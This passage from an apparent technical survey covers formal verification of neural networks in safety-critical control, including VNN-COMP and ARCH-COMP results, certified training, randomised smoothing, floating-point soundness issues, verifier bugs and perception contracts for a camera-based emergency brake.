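| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" is never the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
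| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, one other network: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

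Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found counterexamples to 36 and timed out on five. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable, because the system is designed to favour its previous advice and may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the eighth property was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the table it was meant to approximate. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

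These properties concern one piece of advice at a time, so proving them does not show that two aircraft will avoid each other over a whole encounter.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five inputs to one network. For one input, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.025 in each input value alters the advice, but found a change of up to 0.05 that does. Checking larger changes also took much longer. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

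The same networks are now easy to verify. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification programs, includes 186 queries based on the ten properties and allows less than two minutes for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs solved all 186, including the seventh property, on which Reluplex had timed out. They proved 139 queries and found counterexamples to the other 47. Part of the speed-up comes from graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use.

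### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run every program on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an unanswered query earns none. Because some programs have bugs, a wrong answer loses 150 points.

The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, each a set of queries. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 13 programs. Its main track had 24 of these benchmarks, with 3,373 queries.

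| Program (2026) | Proved | Violated | Share of main track solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% |

Vibecheck is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It came close to the winner, which builds on years of research. SuperSimple is deliberately basic: it searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without any splitting. Its 46% roughly indicates how many queries are easy. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so splitting matters mainly for proofs.

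The overall percentages depend heavily on the choice of queries. Almost a third of the main track comes from a single benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of its queries. Without them, its share would be 91%. Results for individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
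| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. If the allowed change is small enough, nearly every unit stays either active or inactive for all allowed inputs, so the verifier has few cases to consider.

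The benchmarks also include simplified perception tasks for vehicles. One uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2 on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any small change to the image, and α,β-CROWN proved it for 66 of 72 queries.

Another benchmark sets preconditions on the scene instead of on individual pixels. It connects a network that generates images of a vehicle ahead to a second network that estimates the vehicle's distance from the image. The combined network has five inputs, the true distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and the property to verify is that the estimated distance is close to the true one. α,β-CROWN proved the property for eight of the 21 queries and found counterexamples for 12. These queries are much closer to what an engineer wants to know about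 an emergency brake, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

### Where verifiers run out of time

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 queries in the main track, and 190 of them belong to five image-classification benchmarks. They include 77 queries about vision transformers, 40 about CIFAR-100 and 23 about TinyImageNet.

Transformers are hard to verify because they multiply computed values together and use smooth functions with no linear pieces. Splitting on the sign of a unit therefore does not make the network linear, and the verifier has to use approximations over smaller and smaller ranges. The benchmark's networks are already much smaller than usual, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The queries allow each pixel to change by just one step out of 255.

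A different program, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 transformer queries. This result needs confirmation, because nobody knows the correct answers and the second-best program proved only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so an incorrect claim of proof would be hard to detect. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

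The traffic-sign networks round their internal values to +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 queries, and no program proved any of them.

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by minimising an upper bound on the loss over a box of inputs around each training image. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the results below, standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved local robustness.

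| Data and largest change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

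Certified training makes networks much less accurate. An ordinary ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best network with certified training misclassifies about 15%. For changes of up to 8/255, the error rate is above 40%. The wide CIFAR-10 network is slightly more accurate than the normal one for changes of up to 2/255, but the verifier times out on it more than twice as often, so fewer images have a proof. Kaulen concludes that the time complete verification takes is becoming a major obstacle to further progress in certified training.

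These proofs often cover only tiny sets of inputs. In a benchmark on recognising objects in a room from camera images, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries. The camera movements in those queries are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A moving car's camera shifts much further than that between one image and the next.

Scale is a problem for the emergency brake too. A colour image with a million pixels gives the network three million inputs, about 20 times as many as VGGNet-16 takes. Each local robustness proof covers only one image and those close to it, and at 30 images a second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 images. If each proof took 100 seconds, the time limit for CIFAR-100 in the competition, one computer would need 125 days to complete the proofs for that hour.

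## What a proof about a trained network does not establish

Even if a faster verifier could complete the proofs for that hour of driving within the hour, engineers would know only that small changes to the recorded images do not alter the classifier's output, not whether that output was right. A verifier proves only the property that someone has written down, and nobody can write "this image contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values.

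### The missing specification

The collision-avoidance networks in the previous section do have a specification. They approximate a table, so an engineer can look up the right scores for any situation the table covers. The system's designers also knew enough about flying to write properties directly.

Perception has no such table. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that specifying the inputs is already a problem, even before anyone defines a pedestrian. The precondition should describe the images that the camera will actually deliver, but in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. The precondition can't simply include all images, because most combinations of pixel values look like random noise, for which no particular answer is right. Researchers usually settle for small regions around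 the images in a dataset.

In a 2024 seminar talk recorded by Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, Sydney Katz and others from Stanford University called the specification of image networks an open problem, as important as getting verifiers to handle larger networks. They described work with generative models, the approach used in the competition benchmark that connects an image generator to a distance estimator. With a generator, a specification can refer to a vehicle 20 metres ahead. But the generator is itself a trained network, and if it draws the vehicle at the wrong distance, a proof that the estimator agrees with it gives little assurance about real images. The usefulness of the proof therefore depends on testing a sample of generated images against real ones.

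### Specifying the whole system

Seshia (2017), in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, proposes a way round the problem, which is to specify the whole system and leave the classifier without a specification of its own. For an emergency brake, the specification is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{dist}(\text{car},\text{object})>\Delta\big)$$

where **G** means "at all times" and Δ is a minimum distance. The formula does not mention pixels, and every quantity in it is one that engineers can measure.

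With this specification, a wrong output matters only if it brings the car too close to something. Seshia and co-workers used this to narrow the search for dangerous errors in a simulated emergency brake. They analysed the brake twice, first assuming that the classifier is always right and then assuming that it is always wrong. A car that needs 40 metres to stop will hit an obstacle that first appears 20 metres ahead under both assumptions, but if the obstacle leaves the lane in time, the car is safe under both. The classifier's answer matters only in scenarios that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second.

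A second program then varied the brightness and the position of the car ahead in those scenarios to find images that the classifier got wrong. One of the errors it found in Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, was probably harmless, but another was a real hazard. The search covers only a sample of scenes, so it cannot prove that there are no failures.

Cordeiro and colleagues set out what a proof would require. It has three steps:

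1. The network has some property, stated in terms of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with this property gives a component with a second property, stated in physical terms.
3. Any component with the second property keeps the whole system safe.

For collision avoidance, the second step mostly involves converting distances, angles and speeds to the scale of the network's inputs. The mathematics is simple, but mistakes are easy to make. *Vehicle* (2024) observes that engineers usually write the same specification three times, for three tools with different input formats, and presents a language in which they write it once.

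For a camera, the second step would have to connect pixel values to what is on the road, and nobody has a specification of that connection. The system-level formula therefore identifies which classifier errors matter, but proving the formula still requires an assumption about how wrong the classifier can be.

### Robustly wrong answers

Local robustness, the usual substitute for a specification, starts from an image that a person has already labelled, so it does not require a definition of a pedestrian. But a network's output can be both robust and wrong. If a classifier overlooks a wheelchair user in a recorded image, a verifier may be able to prove that it overlooks the same person in every slightly altered copy.

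The proof also covers very few images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If each number may change by at most two, it can take at most five values, so the region around one photograph contains about one in 10⁵²⁵¹ of all possible images. Most of the images outside the region are noise that no camera would produce, but a second photograph of the same object will almost certainly be outside it too.

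Chaterji, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Resilient Cyberphysical Systems and their Application Drivers* that verifiers check regions around a limited set of test images, and that users assume the results carry over to unseen images. This assumption requires the unseen images to come from the same distribution as the test images, which no verifier proves.

Running the verifier on each new image as it arrives could show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct, because nobody has labelled the image.

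### Certified accuracy is an estimate

Researchers summarise these proofs as certified accuracy. Each proof is exact, but certified accuracy is a share of the test images, so for new images it is only an estimate. As an illustration, if a verifier certifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images, the 95% interval for the certified accuracy on new images is

$$0.9\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{10{,}000}}\approx0.9\pm0.006$$

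or about 89.4% to 90.6%. The interval applies only to new images from the test distribution. If all the test images show dry roads, it says nothing about snow.

Certified accuracy can depend heavily on which images are tested. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), six networks trained in the same way had an average certified accuracy of 14.1% on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. One of the six scored 5.6% on the first 500 test images. A random sample of 500 would rarely be off by more than about three percentage points, so those images were probably not typical of the rest.

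The arithmetic of failure-free tests also applies to certified images. Even if a verifier certified all 10,000 images, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the network would misclassify, or lack a proof for, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images. The emergency brake's limit is 300 times stricter, and showing that the brake meets it would take as many independent encounters with the proofs as without them.

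Unlike testing, certified accuracy covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If it is 90%, no attack that changes each test image by at most the allowed amount can cause errors on more than 10% of them.

### What certified training does and what it costs

Verifiers can prove very little about most networks without certified training, which tries to reduce the largest loss anywhere in the region around each training image. Finding this largest loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training relies on two approximations:

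$$L_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ \max_{x'\text{ in region}}L(f(x'),y)\ \le\ L_{\text{interval}}$$

The lower value comes from adversarial training, which searches the region for a harmful change and trains the network on the altered image. The upper value comes from interval bound propagation. Networks trained only on the lower value resist known attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove them robust. Networks trained only on the upper value are easy to verify but less accurate, because the intervals widen from layer to layer and training has to restrict the network severely to keep them narrow. Training with tighter bounds has generally given worse results, apparently because they make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise.

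The most successful recent methods combine the two. A typical one minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

with α between 0 and 1. Lowering α makes the network more accurate on ordinary images. Up to a point it also raises certified accuracy, which then falls steeply.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a certified network with the help of a second network, the teacher, which has had only adversarial training. During the attack part of its training, the certified network learns to match the teacher's class probabilities instead of a single correct label. The table compares the two networks. "Under attack" is the share of images that stayed correctly classified under a standard collection of strong attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

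| Data and largest change per pixel | Teacher: ordinary images | Teacher: under attack | Certified network: ordinary images | Certified network: under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

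These certified accuracies are close to the best available for ReLU networks. The best networks Kaulen trained do slightly better on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a specialised design called SortNet reaches 40.4%.

The teachers' certified accuracy is close to zero. The verifier failed to prove any teacher robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. Yet in three of the four settings, the teacher withstood more attacks than the certified network did, so the lack of a proof does not show that a network is fragile.

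For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, certified training raised the error rate on ordinary images from 11% to 21%. That increase might be worth accepting where attackers are the main danger. But an emergency braking system mostly receives images that nobody has tampered with, and on those a network trained without certification makes about half as many mistakes.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method, randomised smoothing, gives up certainty in exchange for scale. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get the same answer, then the majority answer cannot change for any image within the distance

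$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This works because a slightly altered image has nearly the same set of noisy copies as the original, so the majority cannot suddenly disappear. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The formula does not depend on the network's structure, so it works for networks far too large for an exact verifier. But nobody can try every noisy copy, so *p* has to be estimated from a sample. If about 690 copies all get the same answer, *p* is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, *R* is then 0.58, which covers a change of about 2.7/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image. Doubling *R* without adding noise would require *p* to be about 0.9999984, and establishing that would take about 4.2 million copies.

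De Palma calls the result a probabilistic certificate. At 99.9% confidence per image, about ten of 10,000 certificates could be false. The guarantee also applies only to the network's majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. With 690 copies of each image and 30 images a second, a car would have to run the network about 20,000 times a second. The noise usually lowers accuracy. The certificate still shows only that the answer is stable.

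### The network on paper and the network that runs

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers. The computer in a car uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the computer cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1.

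Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like these to hide faults from verifiers. They added a few units to a network that reads handwritten digits. These units compute such a sum and make the network answer wrongly if the result shows that a particular precision or order of addition was used. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classified 98.11% correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, on the same graphics processor with the same software.

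Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, in ten configurations. All ten configurations detected the easiest of the order-dependent faults, but all missed the hardest one and the fault that depended on precision, so they certified networks that could behave quite differently in use. That hardest order-dependent fault did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, though it could appear in one that adds the numbers in a different order.

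These networks were sabotaged by people who knew how the networks would run, so the danger is greater for an engineer who buys or downloads a network than for one who trains it. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores very slightly and affects the answer only when two classes are almost tied. But a change in the computation can matter even without sabotage. Szász and colleagues cite other work that produced adversarial inputs merely by reordering the additions.

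The engineer may not know the order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX, the standard file format for verification, does not specify it. Software that runs the network may merge layers to save time or choose among several ways of computing the same layer, and on a graphics processor this choice can differ between runs. The camera and the image-processing software also alter each image before the network receives it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy when this whole chain is included.

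One remedy is to fix the hardware, the precision and the exact order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed with the same steps and rounding rules are then sound for the network as it runs. Another remedy is to convert the network to integers, often 8-bit, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as they do not overflow. Verifying such networks requires different methods from those the leading verifiers use.

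### False proofs and how to check them

Verifiers are complicated programs, and ordinary bugs make some of their proofs wrong. Competitions between verifiers do not reliably expose these bugs because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other verifier finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every query about a set of vision transformers, but that result later turned out to be unsound.

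Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else, which left 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. If a verifier reports that a property holds when one of these counterexamples violates it, the reported proof is wrong.

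α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both made false claims about two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small patch of values with its mean. Both programs used the same library to compute bounds, and the library wrongly assumed that the patches always lie exactly side by side. Its developers have since fixed the bug. An engineer who had used one program to confirm the other's result would have learned nothing, because they shared the fault. The 2023 version of Marabou made false claims about three other networks, and the cause remains unknown. No verifier made a false claim about any of the other 21 networks.

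A verifier can guard against its own bugs by producing a proof that a much simpler program, a proof checker, can confirm. Checking a proof that no counterexample exists takes more work than checking a counterexample. Suppose that in one case of a branch-and-bound search, a counterexample would have to satisfy

$$a\le1,\quad b\le2,\quad a+b\ge4$$

Adding the first two conditions gives *a* + *b* ≤ 3, which contradicts the third. The verifier records which conditions to add and with what weights. The checker repeats the addition and confirms that the recorded cases cover every possibility. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the contradiction, but a hard query may have very many cases.

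Marabou can produce such proofs. Its original checker used floating-point arithmetic, so it was open to rounding errors. Researchers have since written a checker in Imandra, a language designed for formal proofs. The new checker uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot be used to test most others. Even a checked proof applies only to the mathematical description of the network, unless it accounts for rounding and the order of operations in the running program.

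### Proofs about ordinary software

Engineers solved similar problems for ordinary aircraft software years ago by using several tools together, as *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes. Astrée proves that C programs of up to a few million lines contain no run-time errors, such as invalid memory accesses or arithmetic overflows. CompCert then translates the C code into machine code, with a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning if the C code has no undefined behaviour. Astrée's proof establishes that condition, so what engineers prove about the source code also holds for the machine code that runs on the aircraft.

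Such proofs used to take great effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

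"No memory errors" is a convenient specification because it follows from the rules of the programming language and means the same for a brake as for a music player. A camera-based brake also contains a good deal of ordinary software, including the program that applies the brakes and the code that runs the network. If proofs about that code become easy to produce, engineers may be able to show that the running network does exactly what the verifier assumed, which would remove much of the difference between the network that was verified and the one that runs.

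Even if proofs were easy to produce, they would not establish which images contain pedestrians. An AI system could propose a definition of such images in terms of pixel values, and a verifier could try to prove that the classifier agrees with it. But people would have to check the definition against labelled images, which would again mean estimating an error rate from a sample.

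## Proving a control loop safe when the network's error is bounded

A proof that a car never comes too close to an object has to cover the whole closed loop. Engineers therefore analyse the network together with the equations that describe how the car moves.

### Reachability analysis

The reachable set contains every state that a system can get into from given starting states within a given time. Engineers can rarely compute it exactly, so reachability analysis computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that length of time. When a neural network controls the machine, the analysis repeats four steps for every control cycle:

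1. Take a set of states, such as all distances between 90 and 100 metres combined with all speeds between 19 and 20 metres per second.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's output over all of these states, using the methods that verify a network alone.
3. Apply the equations of motion to every combination of state and output within the bounds. This gives a set that contains every state the machine can pass through during the cycle.
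4. Check this set for unsafe states. If there are none, start the next cycle from the states that are possible at the end of this one.

An unsafe state in the computed set does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the machine may never reach that state.

The computed set tends to become less accurate with every cycle, because each cycle starts from a set that is already too large. Suppose a car starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and in each cycle the controller steers it halfway back. After ten cycles the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A tool that tracks only ranges finds that the offset is between −1 and 1 metre and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. When it adds the two ranges, it gets an offset of up to 1.5 metres either way, because the ranges do not record that a car on the left always moves right. The range grows by half in every cycle and reaches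 58 metres either way after ten.

Linear bounds preserve how the correction depends on the offset. Suppose they guarantee that the network's correction is always within 5 centimetres of half the offset. If the largest possible offset is *r* metres, the next one is at most *r*/2 + 0.05, so the bound falls from 1 metre to 0.55, then to 0.325, and levels off at 0.1. The bound falls because steering shrinks the range of possible offsets faster than the approximation error enlarges it. In a system where small differences between starting states grow over time, the effect of the approximation error also grows.

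Tools can also split the starting set, as in branch and bound, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Dividing each of six variables' ranges into four parts gives 4,096 pieces.

### The 2026 competition for neural network controllers

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four reachability tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) did on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. None of the networks has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and the largest number of inputs is 12. The properties cover periods from under a second to 40 seconds. The table shows some of the results, with computing times where they are informative.

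| Benchmark | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Small vehicle driving to a target | 10 s | Three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | CORA proved it in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
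| Robot avoiding an obstacle, training on sets of states | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Airplane staying level and on course | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 10 s | CORA proved it, but only from a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No tool proved it |

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. The property to prove is that the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

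The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but one was easier to verify because it was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. This method is the closed-loop counterpart of certified training. CORA's proof for the other controller took about 180 times as long.

The spacecraft's simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set grows until it is useless. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, which allows a higher speed at a greater distance. The rule is nonlinear in the variables the tools track, because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. The cart is probably difficult because its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 cycles, and each one can add to the approximation error. CORA's proof covers 40% of the starting range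 in each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the starting set's volume.

One benchmark tests an aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives climb and descent advice. A pilot can follow the same advice with different accelerations, and the full property covers every choice. The tools checked two simpler cases, in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. With the middle choice, they proved the property for two of the four starting climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the more dangerous choice, they proved it for only one.

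The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the four tools solved essentially the same ones in both years. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

All of these controllers receive the true state of the machine. The cruise controller, for example, gets the exact gap and speeds, so the proofs do not cover errors in estimating the gap or detecting the other car from camera images. Extending the proofs to a camera requires calculating which images it could produce from a given set of states. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, do this by modelling how an image changes geometrically as the state changes. This works only to the extent that the geometric model matches what the camera records.

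According to *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), a more practical approach is to replace the perception system with an approximation, so that the analysis deals with a few physical quantities instead of an image. The simplest approximation is the true value of each quantity plus a bounded error.

### A braking proof with a bounded error

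With such a bound, the proof for the emergency brake takes only a few lines. Suppose, for illustration, that the car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, that its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and that the controller makes a decision ten times a second. The stopping distance is

$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 8}=25\text{ metres}$$

The car travels 2 metres in each control cycle. If the controller does not brake now, its next chance comes 2 metres further on, so it must brake whenever the true distance is 27 metres or less. If the measured distance is off by at most *b* metres, the controller must brake whenever the measured distance is 27 + *b* metres or less.

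To prove this rule is safe, suppose the car is at least 25 metres away at the start of a cycle. If the controller brakes, the car stops in time. If the controller does not brake, the measured distance must be more than 27 + *b* metres, so the true distance is more than 27 metres. At the start of the next cycle, the true distance is still more than 25 metres, so the same argument applies. A property that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves is called an inductive invariant. It covers a drive of any length, whereas reachability analysis normally stops at a chosen time.

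Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a more general rule for a car approaching a stop sign. If *d* is the distance to the sign, *v* the speed, *B* the braking rate, *A* the highest acceleration and τ the length of a cycle, the car may accelerate only if

$$2Bd\ \ge\ v^2+(A+B)(A\tau^2+2\tau v)$$

The right-hand side accounts for the distance the car covers during the cycle and for the higher speed from which it may then have to stop. With *A* = 0, the emergency-brake numbers again give 27 metres. If the car could accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, the limit would be about 27.5 metres. KeYmaera X, a computer theorem prover, can check proofs of such rules.

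A larger error bound makes the car brake earlier than necessary. If *b* is 3 metres, the car brakes at a measured 30 metres, when the true distance may be 33 metres, so it may stop 8 metres short of the obstacle. Only overestimates of the distance are dangerous, so if the network never overestimates by more than 10%, braking at a measured 29.7 metres is enough, however much it underestimates.

A missed obstacle has no measured distance, so no value of *b* describes the error. If the classifier outputs "clear" while a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the proof's assumption is false and its conclusion does not follow.

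Engineers can extend the proof to cover brief missed detections. If the classifier never misses an obstacle for more than *k* cycles in a row, the car may travel another 2*k* metres before it gets a measurement, so it must brake at a measured distance of 27 + 2*k* + *b* metres. Allowing for misses of half a second adds 10 metres. But if the classifier misses the obstacle all the way to the collision, an earlier braking point does not help.

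### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start with the braking rule and work out how much error it tolerates. Suppose the car brakes at a measured 35 metres because braking earlier would be a nuisance. The measured distance must then not exceed 35 metres whenever the true distance is 27 metres or less. Any measurement is safe when the car is further away, since it will still have at least 25 metres left at the next cycle. This requirement is a simple perception contract, a bound on perception error that depends on the system's state and is enough to prove the rest of the system safe.

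*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) presents an early version of this method for a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn. The researchers predicted the network's typical estimate from the true position, then calculated the largest set of estimates around it that would keep the vehicle safe. In simulation, they measured how often the network's estimates fell within this set. More than 90% did in some conditions, but the estimates matched the set poorly at other vehicle positions.

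Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, turned this into a general theory. Their main theorem states that a system with a camera and a neural network is safe under the following conditions:

- With perfect perception, the system has an invariant that keeps it safe in a model of the environment.
- The model allows everything that the real environment can do.
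- Every estimate that the network produces satisfies the contract, meaning that the controller preserves the invariant when it acts on the estimate.

A computer can check the first condition and whether a proposed contract is strict enough to preserve the invariant. But without a specification for images, nobody can prove that the network always satisfies the contract, so engineers have to test this on images taken from known positions.

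In one of their case studies, a simulated electric car drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software uses them to estimate the car's distance *d* from the centre of the lane, in metres, and its angle ψ to the lane, in radians. Astorga and colleagues measure how far the car is from its ideal position with

$$V=\sqrt{d^2+\psi^2}$$

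The first invariant required that *V* never increase. This was too strict near the centre of the lane, where a car can tolerate larger errors in *d* and ψ than it can near the edge. If the car is slightly to the right of the centre and the network places it slightly to the left, the controller steers further right and *V* increases, although the car is in no danger. The revised invariant therefore allows *V* to increase as long as it stays at or below 1, which still keeps the car well inside its lane.

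Even with this change, the network often failed when the car was near the edge of the road and facing away from the lane, and the controller then drove the car off the road. Astorga and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and angles into 40 regions and looked for a separate contract in each. In the unsafe regions, the contracts could cover only the images that the system had handled safely. These contracts describe what the network would have to achieve in those regions, but the network does not yet meet them.

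*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also applies the method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates, which have 6 and 12 state variables respectively. Their method can identify conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

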